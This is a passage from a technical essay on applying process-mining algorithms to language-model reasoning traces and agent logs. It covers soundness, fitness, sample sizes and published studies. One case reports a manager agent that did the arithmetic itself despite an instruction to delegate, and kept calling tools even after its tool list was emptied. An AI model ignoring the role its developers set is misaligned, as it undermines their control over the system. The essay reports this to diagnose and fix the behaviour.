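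Later versions handle some of these cases better. In the version that van der Aalst presents, a sublog with one activity needs no further cut, however often the activity occurs, so Plan becomes optional instead of endlessly repeatable. When no cut fits, this version can also separate the empty traces from the rest, or move one activity into a parallel branch and look for a cut among the others. These changes don't help with Compute and Verify. With RPVCA in the log, they become two parallel branches that can each repeat any number of times, and without it the algorithm has no third activity to use.

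### Filtering out rare behaviour

The inductive miner is fragile because it gives behaviour seen in one trace as much weight as behaviour seen in fifty. Leemans, Fahland and van der Aalst address this in *Discovering Block-Structured Process Models From Event Logs Containing Infrequent Behaviour*. They aim for an "80% model", a simple diagram that explains most of the log. Their main filter deletes an arrow if its count is less than *k* times the highest count among arrows leaving the same activity, where *k* is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. Other filters remove rare empty traces, ignore occasional repeats of a single activity, and discard events that don't fit a cut.

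At *k* = 0.2, a common setting, the algorithm removes the unexplained answers from the example log but not the accidental reversal, even though both have counts below the cutoff. The strongest arrow out of Plan has a count of 95, so the cutoff is 19, and the arrow from Plan to Verify has a count of 1. The strongest arrow out of Read has a count of 96, so the cutoff is 19.2, and the arrow from Read to Answer has a count of 4.

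The algorithm tries the unfiltered search first at every step and uses the filters only if that search would end in a flower model. On the full log, the unfiltered search finds the sequence cut, so the arrow filter never runs. Filtering arrows would not have helped anyway, because the "VC" in RPVCA lies entirely inside the group of Compute and Verify and would have reached the sublog even without the arrow from Plan. Next, the sublog for Plan and the sublog for Compute and Verify each contain 4 empty traces out of 100. The unfiltered search fails on both, and the filter removes the empty traces as too rare. The algorithm then starts again on the remaining 96 traces of Compute and Verify, where the unfiltered search immediately finds the parallel cut that VC makes possible.

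Next, the algorithm handles repeats. Compute occurs once in 76 of the 96 traces and twice in the other 20, an average of 1.21. Verify is missing from 25 traces (26%), which is enough at this setting to make it optional. In the other 71, it occurs 1.28 times on average. The algorithm treats an activity as happening once if its average is close enough to 1, with *k* setting the tolerance. If both averages qualify, the finished tree is Read, Plan, then Compute and an optional Verify in either order, then Answer.

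That tidy diagram reproduces 76 of the 100 traces, including the one with the reversal but none of the 20 in which the language model went back and calculated again. If the averages do not qualify, the tree allows unlimited repeats, reproduces 96 traces, and again accepts every mixture of Compute and Verify.

An analyst could remove the reversal before mining by dropping every variant with fewer than five traces, which leaves RPCVA, RPCA and RPCVCVA. The algorithm then finds no cut between Compute and Verify, even though the log seems very clean. No arrow out of Verify in their sublog is stronger than the one back to Compute, so no value of *k* can remove that arrow, and the algorithm returns a flower model. In the unfiltered log, the algorithm finds structure between Plan and Answer only because of the accidental trace, and that structure is wrong.

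Some later variants are less all-or-nothing. *Striking a new balance in accuracy and simplicity* describes one that builds the tree from the most likely operator between activities, which it estimates partly from ratios like those heuristic miners use. In *Discovering Block-Structured Process Models from Incomplete Event Logs*, Leemans, Fahland and van der Aalst study logs that are missing behaviour the process allows.

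### What the algorithms guarantee

The inductive miner's main advantage is its guarantees. A model is *sound* if every step in it can happen and the process can always reach a proper end. The alpha miner's Petri net for the example log is unsound, because a case that goes through the planning step can never reach the answer step. Leemans, Fahland and van der Aalst note in *Scalable Process Discovery and Conformance Checking* that neither the alpha miner nor the heuristics miner guarantees soundness. The inductive miner does, because it builds process trees, which are sound however their parts are nested.

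Without filtering, the inductive miner also guarantees perfect fitness. The proof works up from the bottom of the tree. A single activity fits a sublog in which that activity occurs once, and a flower model fits any sublog. Each cut splits the traces so that its operator can recombine them. If the smaller trees fit their sublogs, the larger tree therefore fits the log that was split. Filtering removes this guarantee, and in the example above up to 24 of the 100 traces no longer fit the model. Neither soundness nor fitness shows that the algorithm has found any structure in the log, since a flower model of the whole log has both.

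The third guarantee concerns *rediscovery*, and it is the one that seems to promise the true procedure. Suppose that some process tree really did generate the log. The 2013 paper by Leemans and colleagues proves that the unfiltered algorithm will return a tree that allows exactly the same traces, including ones that are not in the log, under these conditions:

- Each activity appears in only one place in the true tree.
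- The true tree has no silent steps.
- No activity can both start and end the body of a loop.
- The log contains only traces that the true tree allows.
- Every pair of activities that can occur side by side does so somewhere in the log, and every possible first and last activity appears as one.

The last condition requires much less than a complete list of traces. Ten parallel activities can occur in more than 3.6 million orders, but they form only 90 ordered pairs, and a fairly small log could contain them all. Even one mislabelled step can violate the fourth condition by adding a trace that the true tree does not allow.

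Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only which traces are possible, not how often each one occurs.

The same paper describes a more general method that tries every possible way of splitting the log. If the log includes each leaf of the true tree at least once, the results will include that tree, even if it has repeated activities or silent steps. In principle, this method could therefore find the better tree for Compute and Verify. But the search is infeasible for most real logs, and it returns a set of trees without identifying the true one.

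Nobody knows whether any process tree generates a language model's labelled steps, and the algorithm gives no warning when the conditions fail. A flower model is easy to recognise as a failure, but parallel branches caused by one odd trace look just like branches that are really parallel.

The size of the log is less of a problem. In experiments reported in *Scalable Process Discovery and Conformance Checking*, algorithms with strong guarantees handled tens of thousands of events, and the alpha and heuristics miners handled millions. A hundred responses of the average ThinkARM length would contain about 27,400 events. For larger logs, Leemans and colleagues introduce a variant of the inductive miner that reads the log once and then splits only the directly-follows graph. This is much faster, but logs with the same graph, such as the original example log and the altered one, always produce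 the same tree.

### Where reasoning text is likely to break the assumptions

The inductive miner builds trees with only one leaf per activity, a restriction that *Process Discovery for Structured Program Synthesis* (2020) notes. The miner therefore depends on a label referring to the same job wherever it appears in the log. An insurer can usually assume this of "inspection", but labels for reasoning are much broader. A sentence that ThinkARM labels Implement might belong to a first attempt, a test on a small example or a recalculation during a check, and a single leaf has to represent all of them.

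Broad labels also fill the directly-follows graph with arrows. ThinkARM's eight labels form 56 ordered pairs of different labels, and a response of 274 sentences contains 273 neighbouring pairs, so it may not take many responses before every label has directly followed every other. Suppose this happens in a log where every trace starts with Read and ends with Answer. Choice and sequence cuts fail because arrows connect every pair of labels in both directions. A parallel cut fails because each group needs a label that can start a trace, and only Read can. A loop cut fails because only Answer should have arrows into the redo part, but Read has them too. The inductive miner would return one flower model for the entire log, and collecting more traces would not help, since new traces cannot remove arrows.

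In the example log, more specific labels still produce a model that allows an unchecked second calculation. Suppose an analyst numbers the rounds, so that RPCVCVA becomes R, P, C1, V1, C2, V2, A. With the rare variants removed, the graph then has no loops, and van der Aalst's version of the algorithm finds a sequence in which V1, C2 and V2 are independently optional. The tree therefore allows C2 without V2, although the two always occur together in the log.

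This is a small case of long-range dependence, where one choice affects a later one. Van der Aalst explains that a process tree can represent such a link only by duplicating the activities in between, and that tree-based miners generally cannot discover such trees. Suppose a language model either guesses an answer early and tests it at the end, or derives the answer and skips the test. A tree with one leaf per activity would allow all four combinations, including an untested guess. Such links are probably common in reasoning text, because a language model can draw on everything it has written so far when it writes the next step. The heuristics miner's dependency measure does not detect them either, because it counts only neighbouring steps.

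Backtracking causes a different problem, because a language model might go back to either the calculation or the plan after a failed check. Take a log with the variants RPCVA, RPCVCVA and RPCVPCVA. The returns go to two different steps, so they don't form a block with a single entry. The inductive miner therefore finds no cut for Plan, Compute and Verify and produces a flower model of all three. The heuristics miner works better on this log. With enough traces of each variant, it draws one arrow from Verify to Compute and another from Verify to Plan.

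Researchers have extended the inductive miner to handle structures that are not nested blocks. *A Novel Approach to Discover Switch Behaviours in Process Mining* (2021) lets the model include switches between branches, which made flower models less likely in its evaluation. The algorithm sometimes has to remove switches to keep the model sound, but removing too many can lower fitness. *Unlocking Non-Block-Structured Decisions* (2025) builds on a modeling language that already allowed parallel activities outside the block structure. It adds *choice graphs*, which allow decisions outside that structure too. These extensions seem to suit backtracking better than the 2013 algorithm does.

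Nested backtracking is harder to model. A language model might interrupt a calculation to check a formula, interrupt the check to work through a special case, and then return to each unfinished task in turn. An exact process model has to represent how many tasks are still open. A process tree cannot do this for unlimited depth, because sequences, choices, parallel branches and loops over a fixed set of activities describe only patterns that a machine with fixed memory could recognise. The tree can allow the returns, but it cannot require each one to match an earlier interruption. If the nesting never goes beyond two or three levels, an analyst could give each level its own labels, such as "Compute" and "Compute within a check". The labeller would then have to track the level correctly through the whole trace, and the same events would be spread over more activities, leaving less evidence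 for each arrow.

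## What miners have recovered from the traces of language models

The most direct evidence of how these miners perform on language models comes from agent logs. Studies of reasoning text, such as ThinkARM, count how often one kind of step follows another but don't build a process model from the counts.

### Three miners on ten logs of agent runs

Cho and colleagues gave each message in an agent's run one label, usually the name of the tool the agent called. If a message contained no tool call or command, the label recorded who sent it and what type of content it held. The logs therefore include replies from tools and users as well as the agent's actions, but have no labels for kinds of reasoning.

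The researchers ran the alpha, heuristics and inductive miners with the default settings of PM4Py, an open-source process-mining library, and published results for ten of their twelve datasets. The table shows six. SWE-agent is a coding agent that fixes problems in software, WebArena consists of tasks on websites, GUI-Odyssey covers phone apps, and the three tau2-bench logs come from simulated customer service. (One of the other four, Mind2Web, contains reference demonstrations of web tasks, so not every log records a language model at work.)

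| Log | Activities | Alpha fitness | Heuristics fitness | Heuristics precision | Inductive precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-agent | 24 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| WebArena | 24 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| tau2-bench airline | 17 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| tau2-bench retail | 18 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| tau2-bench telecom | 42 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
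| GUI-Odyssey | 6 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

The alpha miner failed on all ten logs, with fitness between 0.05 and 0.63. The heuristics miner's fitness was at least 0.95 on every log, and the inductive miner's was perfect or within half a percent of perfect. But both produced very permissive models. Cho and colleagues report a mean precision of 0.45 for the heuristics miner and 0.25 for the inductive miner, although the ten published rows average slightly less, 0.42 and 0.24.

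Precision is low when a process model allows many continuations that don't appear in the log. PM4Py normally compares the model with the log after every distinct beginning of a run. If only one run begins in a certain way, the log contains one continuation of that beginning, and a process model that allows seven continuations scores 1/7, or 0.14, at that point. SWE-agent's log has many such points because its 2,000 runs follow 1,730 distinct paths. The inductive miner's Petri net for this log has 70 transitions for 24 activities, so 46 transitions must be silent steps, which let a run skip or repeat parts of the net.

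The telecom log, by contrast, has only five distinct paths across 1,824 runs, so a miner can reproduce them without allowing many others. Cho and colleagues attribute the log's high precision to its having the most constrained workflow of the ten. But the airline and retail logs, from the same benchmark, have precision as low as SWE-agent's.

Different labels may explain much of the gap. The alpha miner creates exactly one transition per activity, but its telecom net has 4 transitions rather than 42. In the other nine logs, the number of transitions matches the number of activities. Telecom runs also average about 63 events in the prediction experiments, and 1,824 runs of that length with 42 labels would be unlikely to follow only five paths. The miners therefore probably received a telecom log with much coarser labels. If so, 0.80 doesn't show that a miner can recover a precise procedure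 from detailed tool calls.

### A simpler automaton

Cho and colleagues instead propose an *automaton*, which is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state as it reads each activity. They build it in three steps, which we can follow on the example log of reasoning traces.

1. **Build a prefix tree.** The tree has one state for every distinct beginning of a trace. RPCVA and RPCA share the states for R, RP and RPC and then split. The whole example log needs 14 states, including the start.
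2. **Merge the states that share a last activity.** RPC, RPCVC and RPVC all end in Compute, so they become a single state. This leaves six states, one for the start and one for each activity.
3. **Drop the transitions that occurred only once**, unless a state has no other way out. This removes the arrow from Plan to Verify.

The result is the directly-follows graph without its rarest arrow. It reproduces 99 of the 100 traces, including the four RA traces that the heuristics miner failed to reproduce at a threshold of 0.9. It also allows RPCVCA, in which the second calculation is unchecked. Every state counts as an acceptable end, so a trace that stops after planning also fits perfectly.

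On the twelve real datasets, the automata have between 7 and 43 states. These counts are of little use for understanding the agents, because the construction always gives one more state than the number of labels. The fitness scores are more informative. Cho and colleagues built each automaton from 80% of the runs, and its fitness on the remaining 20% was at least 0.997. Most of the runs in that 20% had an overall sequence that didn't occur in the other 80%, so memorised runs alone can't explain the high fitness.

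High fitness is only useful if the automaton also rejects some sequences. Cho and colleagues tested this with random sequences and with real runs whose events they had shuffled. The automata rejected all of the random sequences and at least 99.9% of the shuffled runs. These figures are not comparable with the miners' precision, because a shuffled run counts as rejected if a single step fails, whereas precision penalises every continuation that is allowed but never used in the traces. Cho and colleagues do not report the automata's precision on the miners' measure.

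### What the automaton leaves out

Shuffled runs are easy to reject in SWE-agent's log because the agent's actions alternate with replies from the environment, such as the output of a command. These replies make up half of the events. The automaton's state records only the last event, so almost every time the agent has to choose an action, the state is "a reply has just arrived". It does not record whether the agent last searched, edited a file or ran a test.

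The automaton therefore allows the agent's actions in almost any order, as long as a reply separates them. For the agent's own decisions, it is close to a flower model. Shuffling a run puts two actions or two replies next to each other, which the automaton forbids. In an example from Cho and colleagues, the automaton rejects a run after a navigation step is swapped with a reply, because one reply can't follow another. A harder test would leave the replies in place and shuffle only the agent's actions. The automaton would probably accept many of those runs.

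The researchers also tested smaller changes. The automata rejected at least 90% of runs in which two neighbouring events were swapped. When the researchers deleted one event, the rejection rate ranged from 61% on the telecom log to 98% on a log of coding tasks. An analyst looking for skipped steps would therefore miss more than a third of these deletions on the telecom log.

Another measure of how much the automaton has recovered is how well it predicts the next event. Its predictions come from the counts on the arrows out of each state, converted into probabilities. On five of the datasets, the average uncertainty about the next event is 2.44 bits if you know only how common each event is, equivalent to a choice between about 5.4 equally likely events. Knowing the automaton's state reduces this to 0.93 bits, or about 1.9 events.

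That is a large improvement, but a plain table of how often one event follows another matches the automaton's predictions to within 0.0009 bits on all twelve datasets. Methods that use more of the run's history lower the average to 0.73 bits, so some of the order in these runs extends beyond neighbouring pairs of events.

In the SWE-agent log, uncertainty about the next event falls from 2.16 bits to 1.06 when the last event is known and to 0.80 when the last two are. Knowing the event before the reply helps because it is usually the agent's own previous action. The replies are almost perfectly predictable, so most of the 1.06 bits must come from the half of events in which the agent chooses. Each choice would then carry about 2.1 bits of uncertainty, roughly the same as a choice among four equally likely options. The automaton has recovered the turn-taking and some of the agent's preferences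 for common actions, but little of the order in which the agent works.

Such a model can still be useful. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini predict the next event in retail runs. Its predictions were correct 27.6% of the time when it was given only the run so far. Adding the next-step probabilities and 15 common continuations raised this to 65.1%, while adding the full graph instead raised it to 52.2%.

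### One automaton for four models

The tau2-bench logs contain runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same tasks. An automaton built from all the runs had a fitness of 1.000 on each model's runs. Cho and colleagues conclude that the structure depends more on the surrounding system than on the language model.

The perfect score is weak evidence for this, because the automaton already included transitions from every model. A better test is to build an automaton from one model's runs and replay another model's runs on it. Mean fitness in that test was 0.962 for airline, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, so a model rarely took a step that another model's automaton lacked.

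Those results support the conclusion, but partly because the software requires a tool to reply after every call, so any language model in that system will produce the same alternation of calls and replies. Two models could also use the same arrows at very different rates and still fit each other's automata perfectly. The arrows mostly describe the task and the tools, so to compare how models work, an analyst would need the frequencies, preferably those of longer sequences.

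### A calculator team that ignored its job descriptions

Fournier and colleagues used a task small enough to check by hand. Their application has three agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. A decomposer breaks up expressions, a calculator has arithmetic tools, and a manager is supposed to delegate the work. The researchers ran the team 290 times on 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. Each activity in the log combines an agent with a tool, so a division done by the calculator and one done by the manager count as different activities.

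The agents had instructions to multiply, divide, add and subtract in that order, so a developer would learn little from a graph that showed this order. But the heuristics miner's graph also contained a rare call to the tool for evaluating parentheses, although the formula has none. The logs showed that this happened because the language model had sometimes put parentheses around part of the expression.

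A second graph, from an algorithm that infers dependencies from the times of events, showed the manager calling the arithmetic tools itself, which it did in most runs despite an instruction to delegate. The graph also split after the calculator's division, where either the calculator or the manager did the addition. The researchers asked a language model to find the source of this split in the specification, and it selected the rule about the order of operations. That rule explains why addition comes after division, but not why the agent doing the addition varies.

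To correct the specification, the researchers first gave the manager an empty list of tools, but it still made some of the calls. They then rewrote the task and the manager's description to forbid tool use more strictly, and after that only the calculator called the tools. This is good evidence that the graph had shown a real property of the system, because changing the specification changed the behaviour.

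However, the two main findings hardly required a process model. A table of which agent called which tool would have shown both the parentheses call and the manager's arithmetic. The graph added only the split after division, which depends on order. The paper reports no fitness or precision for either graph, and a single formula can't show how the team handles other expressions.

### Other graphs of agents' work

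The same IBM group has since used mined graphs to repair prompts. In *Semantic Feature Analysis*, David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) combine many runs into a graph whose nodes are model calls that share a system prompt. At each node, they look for features of the output text that distinguish successful runs from failed ones, then add corrections to that node's prompt. This raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks. The gain is evidence for the method as a whole, but not for the graph in particular. The nodes come from the application's own prompts, so the graph mostly identifies which prompt to correct.

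*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* makes a better case for using a graph, because it also tested what happened without one. The method runs conversations with a customer-service agent, labels the agent's replies and draws a directly-follows graph, then looks for points where the agent should check something before continuing. For example, a test might send "yes" before the agent has asked for confirmation. The tests covered an average of 38.8 to 46.0 distinct checkpoints, depending on which of four agents was tested. When a language model wrote tests from the same conversations without the graph, they covered 0.6 to 9.6 fewer.

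The graph for the airline agent has 46 activities and 54 arrows. Cho and colleagues' automaton for an earlier version of the airline benchmark has 17 activities, because it uses tool names instead of descriptions of the replies. The number of activities therefore depends on the choice of labels as well as on the agent. The first graph has so few arrows per activity that it may be missing many paths, which matters less to a tester looking for places to probe than to someone who wants a complete description.

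These graphs all connect consecutive steps. In *AgentTrails*, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) argue that this hides which steps depend on which, since an agent may use a result many steps after producing it, and two neighbouring calls may be unrelated. Their prototype draws an arrow when a later call explicitly refers to an earlier output, such as a file name or identifier. It keeps weaker matches as candidates. A language model can propose changes, which the software accepts only if they are consistent with the order of events.

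In one run, an agent calculated a transition frequency for a hypothetical hydrogen atom. It collected physical constants and other quantities separately, combined them into one intermediate value, and used that value in two energy calculations. The dependency graph shows each of the separate quantities leading to the intermediate value, whereas a directly-follows graph would have linked them one after another in the order the agent produced them.

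Wu and colleagues can also merge the dependency graphs of several runs, but they have no established benchmark for checking whether the recovered dependencies are correct. As a start, they labelled 234 dependencies in ten traces by hand. Their way of recovering dependencies might also work for reasoning text that reuses numbers or named results, but a reused number would show only that the text refers back to it.

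### Phases and loops in reasoning text

ThinkARM covers responses from 15 models, but full reasoning text was available for only seven. Li and colleagues found the same broad order in these seven models' responses. Read, Analyze and Plan are most common at the beginning, Implement peaks in the middle, and Verify increases towards the end, just before Answer. Explore is also more common early, while Monitor is most frequent near the beginning and the end.

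The order of the three phases comes from averaging many responses at each point in their length, so it shows where labels tend to occur, and individual traces may not follow it. For example, if every trace contained one short check, usually late but at varying positions, the average would show verification rising smoothly even though no single trace contained a gradual rise.

Li and colleagues also looked for shorter sequences that distinguish reasoning from other text, using mutual information, which measures how much the presence of a pattern reveals about where a text came from. The patterns that best separated the models' reasoning from their final answers were Explore followed by Monitor, and Verify followed by Explore. Explore followed by Monitor also best separated the reasoning models from models that answer without a reasoning section. Li and colleagues describe the reasoning as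 looping between exploring, monitoring and verifying, whereas the other texts mostly move forward.

Differences in response length complicate this comparison, because a pattern counts as present if it occurs once, and a longer response has more chances to contain it. The seven reasoning models averaged between about 8,800 and 12,900 tokens per response, compared with about 700 to 2,600 for the models without reasoning. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning models also use a much larger share of their tokens for exploring. But the scores don't measure how much more often the loops occur per thousand tokens.

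The same problem affects a comparison of three models trained to reason more briefly. All three started from the same small model, which averaged 9,897 tokens and spent 11.4% of them on verification. The last column gives the highest mutual-information score among patterns that were characteristic of the original model and less common in the shortened one.

| Shortened model | Average tokens | Share on Verify | Highest score for a lost pattern |
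| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 2,437 | 7.0% | 0.38 |
| ThinkPrune | 4,054 | 8.4% | 0.15 |
| A&Z | 5,312 | 9.9% | 0.10 |

For L1 and ThinkPrune, the highest-scoring pattern was Analyze, Verify, Analyze. Li and colleagues conclude that A&Z preserved more of the original structure. But A&Z also preserved the most text, and the three scores rank in the same order as length. The falling share of verification is better evidence that the models with shorter traces reason differently, because a share doesn't automatically rise with length.

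### Which transitions go with correct answers

Li and colleagues also tested whether transitions could predict correctness. They fitted a logistic regression to 500 responses from five open reasoning models, combining weighted features into the probability of a correct answer. The features were three measures of length, the shares of the eight labels, and the frequencies of all 64 possible transitions. The fitting method pushed the weights of less useful features towards zero.

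| Associated with correct answers | Weight | Associated with wrong answers | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explore → Monitor | +0.41 | Share of Explore | −0.54 |
| Explore → Analyze | +0.31 | Explore → Verify | −0.45 |
| Monitor → Analyze | +0.28 | Explore → Answer | −0.41 |
| Answer → Verify | +0.22 | Total length | −0.36 |

After exploring, models more often took stock or analysed the problem again in correct responses, and more often went straight to an answer in wrong ones. On this evidence, the timing of a check also matters. Verification has a positive weight after an answer, but one of the largest negative weights straight after exploration. Li and colleagues suggest that such a check comes too early, before the model has settled on a clear hypothesis.

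Problem difficulty could produce the same pattern. Hard problems probably lead to more exploration, longer responses and more mistakes, and the regression had no feature for difficulty. Forcing a model to monitor after exploring might therefore not improve its accuracy. Comparing correct and wrong responses by one model to the same problem would remove the effect of difficulty, but ThinkARM has only one response from each model to each problem. With 75 features and 500 responses, the regression's choice between closely related transitions may also be unstable.

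### Transitions between clustered states

Yu and colleagues sorted the internal vectors of three small models into five states and counted the transitions between them. They turned the counts into a first-order Markov model and used it to generate artificial sequences of states. They applied the method to six datasets of mathematical, factual and everyday reasoning.

The transitions followed clear patterns. Some groups occurred mostly at the start of a response and others mostly at the end. Yu and colleagues report that responses on SocialIQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations, commonly moved from describing the scenario to evaluating the options and then forming an answer.

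Their own summary of the Llama model's groups doesn't fit that account. It ranks the five groups by typical position in a response, with "answer synthesis" third, "scenario description" fourth and "detailed option evaluation" fifth. Either the names are misleading or the path is not typical of that model. The strong direction of the transitions is little evidence for the account, because the accumulating matrix used to form the groups would tend to produce it anyway.

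### What a miner would probably make of these transitions

Neither Li and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues ran a heuristics or inductive miner on their sequences, but the published ThinkARM transitions allow a fairly confident prediction about the inductive miner. The transitions include arrows from Implement, Verify and Monitor back to Read, and from Answer back to Verify. Together with the loops, these arrows create a path from each of the eight labels to every other.

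The unfiltered algorithm would therefore most likely turn a pooled log of these responses into a flower model, or into parallel branches that allow almost the same traces.

The heuristics miner could do better, because it can ignore arrows that are rare or almost equally common in both directions. It might draw the main route from Read to Answer with a few loops around Explore, Monitor and Verify. But Li and colleagues' regression suggests that the more interesting differences are in which transitions a response uses often, rather than which ones the model can make.

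## Noise, variability and the number of traces needed

A mined graph may lack an arrow because the language model never takes that step or because the analyst sampled too few traces. It may also contain false arrows caused by labelling errors. Sampling more traces fixes the undersampling but can add more false arrows.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare branch

Suppose a language model skips all written work in a fraction *p* of its responses. One sampled response misses this branch with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* independent responses all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a 95% chance of seeing the branch at least once, this has to be below 0.05, which means

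*N* > ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

| Share of responses that take the branch | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Runs for a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For small *p*, the 95% column is close to 3/*p*. By the same rule, if a behaviour never occurs in 100 traces, the analyst can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3%.

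The formula assumes independent responses. That is reasonable for repeated samples from one prompt with fixed settings, but not for several responses to each of many problems, because responses to the same problem tend to resemble each other. When estimating an average rate across problems, survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of responses per problem and ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same problem. With ten responses to each of 100 problems and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 traces give about as precise an estimate as 180 independent ones.

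### Estimating how often a branch occurs

Seeing a branch once says little about how common it is. For the share of runs that take a branch, Fournier and colleagues use the standard formula

*n* = *Z*²*p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²,

where *p* is the observed share, *E* is the acceptable margin of error and *Z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. They applied it to the split they found in their calculator team, where either the calculator or the manager did the addition after a division. Of their 290 runs, 122 reached this point, giving a margin of 5.66 percentage points. A margin of 5 points would take 157.

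These figures imply that about 14 of the 122 runs took the rarer branch. That is 11%, with a margin of error of 5.66 points, so the true share could be from 6% to 17%. Fournier and colleagues considered this good enough for a simple example, but a developer checking whether a change had halved the rate would need many more runs.

They also calculated how many more runs they would need to rule out an unseen third branch. To be 95% sure of catching a branch with a 1% share, they would need 176 more runs through the split. Since only 42% of runs get that far, they would have to run the whole application another 418 times. Likewise, if a language model backtracks in a tenth of its responses, an analyst who wants to know what it does after backtracking needs ten times the number of responses given in the table.

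The formula is unreliable for very rare branches. RPVCA appears once in the example log's 100 traces. The formula gives its share as 1% plus or minus 2 points, a range that includes negative values. An exact binomial calculation gives a range of about 0.03% to 5.4%.

### Seeing every arrow

An analyst usually wants the whole graph, not one branch. Cho and colleagues prove that their automaton will be complete with probability at least 1 − *d* after

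*N* = (1/*p*) ln(*r*/*d*)

traces. Here *r* is the number of arrows in the complete graph, *p* is the chance that a trace contains the rarest of them, and *d* is the acceptable risk of missing any. The proof is short. The chance of missing one particular arrow is at most (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is no more than *e*^(−*Np*). The chance of missing at least one of *r* arrows can't exceed *r* times that. Setting *re*^(−*Np*) equal to *d* and solving for *N* gives the formula.

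For the SWE-agent log, Cho and colleagues take *r* = 51, *p* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.05, which gives 100 × ln 1,020, or 693 traces. This number depends far more on the frequency of the rarest arrow than on the number of arrows. A single arrow would already need 300 traces, but if the rarest arrow appeared in 0.1% of traces instead of 1%, the requirement would be 6,928. Cho and colleagues also found that dependence between traces raised the number needed by about 11% on average.

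The proof does not account for the method's deletion of most arrows that occur only once. An arrow that never occurs twice in the same trace would therefore have to appear in two different traces, which by the same reasoning requires about 920 traces.

The value of 0.01 for *p* also looks too high for this log. Rare commands kept appearing until about 1,200 traces, and a command that first appears that late probably occurs in well under 1% of runs. Cho and colleagues call the bound conservative because fitness on unseen runs reached 0.99 after only 240 traces, but rare steps hardly affect fitness, so it levels off early. An analyst who stops sampling when fitness levels off will have the common arrows but may be missing the unusual ones.

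The bound guarantees the directly-follows graph, but not the process that generated the traces. The example log and the altered log from the first section would have the same graph even if each contained a million traces.

### Estimating what is still missing

The bound requires the probability of the rarest arrow, which an analyst rarely knows. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have caught. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) applies one of their methods, the Chao1 estimator, to event logs. A "species" can be any feature of interest, such as an arrow or a variant. In its usual form, the estimated total is

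*S* = *S*ₒ + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂),

where *S*ₒ is the number of species seen so far, *f*₁ the number seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. Many species seen only once suggest that many more remain unseen. A related quantity, coverage, is the chance that the next trace will belong to a known species. A simple estimate of it is 1 − *f*₁/*N*.

The 2,000 SWE-agent runs follow 1,730 distinct paths, and about 1,640 of these occur once. Coverage is therefore about 18%, so the next run has roughly an 82% chance of following a new path. At most 90 paths can have occurred exactly twice, which puts the Chao1 estimate of the total number of paths above 16,000. Yet a few hundred runs contained almost all the adjacent pairs of steps found in new runs. The log is therefore nearly complete for studying adjacent pairs, but an analyst who wants to know whether agents follow a particular full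 sequence would need a far larger log or coarser labels.

Both estimates can mislead. A small sample may contain no species seen exactly once, which makes the log look complete. Chao1 also assumes that every species would eventually occur again, but one-off errors do not. The 2025 paper notes that coverage still converges despite such errors, because they make up a shrinking share of the sample as it grows. This is unlikely to help with the variants of long reasoning traces. If nearly every trace has a labelling error somewhere, errors will keep creating new variants at the same rate.

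### What examples alone cannot identify

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that no algorithm can identify every regular language from positive examples. A regular language is a set of sequences that a machine with a finite number of states can recognise, and positive examples are sequences that belong to the set. To identify a language, the algorithm may revise its guess after each example but must eventually settle on the right one.

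Suppose one language model can repeat its calculation and check any number of times, while others stop after at most one round, two rounds, three rounds and so on. No algorithm can identify every one of these models from example traces alone. If we show the algorithm only one-round traces, it must eventually output "at most one round", in case that is the model's limit. We then add two-round traces until it outputs "at most two", and continue in this way. An algorithm that can identify every limited model will keep changing its output forever, even though the traces, taken together, are those of the unlimited model.

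An algorithm could avoid this by guessing at some point that any number of rounds is allowed. But if the real limit is three, no later trace will show that the guess is wrong, because the unlimited model allows every trace that the limited one does. Only information about which traces are impossible would help, and an event log doesn't contain any.

Cho and colleagues tested two algorithms, EDSM and RPNI, that are designed to learn from positive and negative examples, but gave them only positive ones. EDSM merged everything into a single state that accepts any sequence. RPNI merged too little, and still had 59,510 states for the SWE-agent log when it reached its two-minute time limit.

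Extra assumptions can make the problem solvable, for example by restricting the possible models. If the last activity alone determines what can come next, the directly-follows graph is the right model and enough traces will reveal it. The conditions for the inductive miner's rediscovery guarantee also restrict the possible models, as does a fixed limit on the number of states. If the assumption is false, the algorithm may still converge, but to the wrong model.

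Another option is to assume that the traces are random draws from a fixed distribution. In Gold's setting, whoever presents the examples can hold back a possible trace indefinitely. Under random sampling, a branch's absence is evidence that it is rare, because a branch with a 1% share would probably have appeared within 299 runs. Alergia, another algorithm in Cho and colleagues' comparison, uses frequencies to decide which states to merge. For SWE-agent, it needed 35 states to match the fitness of their 25-state automaton.

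With an open language model, an analyst can also write the beginning of a trace and sample many continuations from it. Studying what happens after a rare event this way takes much less compute than generating traces until the event occurs.

For language models, finding the branches with a share of at least 1% is probably more useful than recovering the exact set of possible traces, and it can be done from a finite sample. Unless the software cuts off improbable tokens, every token has some chance of coming next, so almost any sequence of steps is possible in principle. A process model that was correct in Gold's sense would therefore be close to a flower model.

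### When more traces make the model worse

Leemans and colleagues distinguish noise, meaning events that are randomly present or absent, from infrequent behaviour, which is rare but real. A reasoning trace is an exact record of what the language model wrote, so noise in the log comes from splitting the text into events and labelling them.

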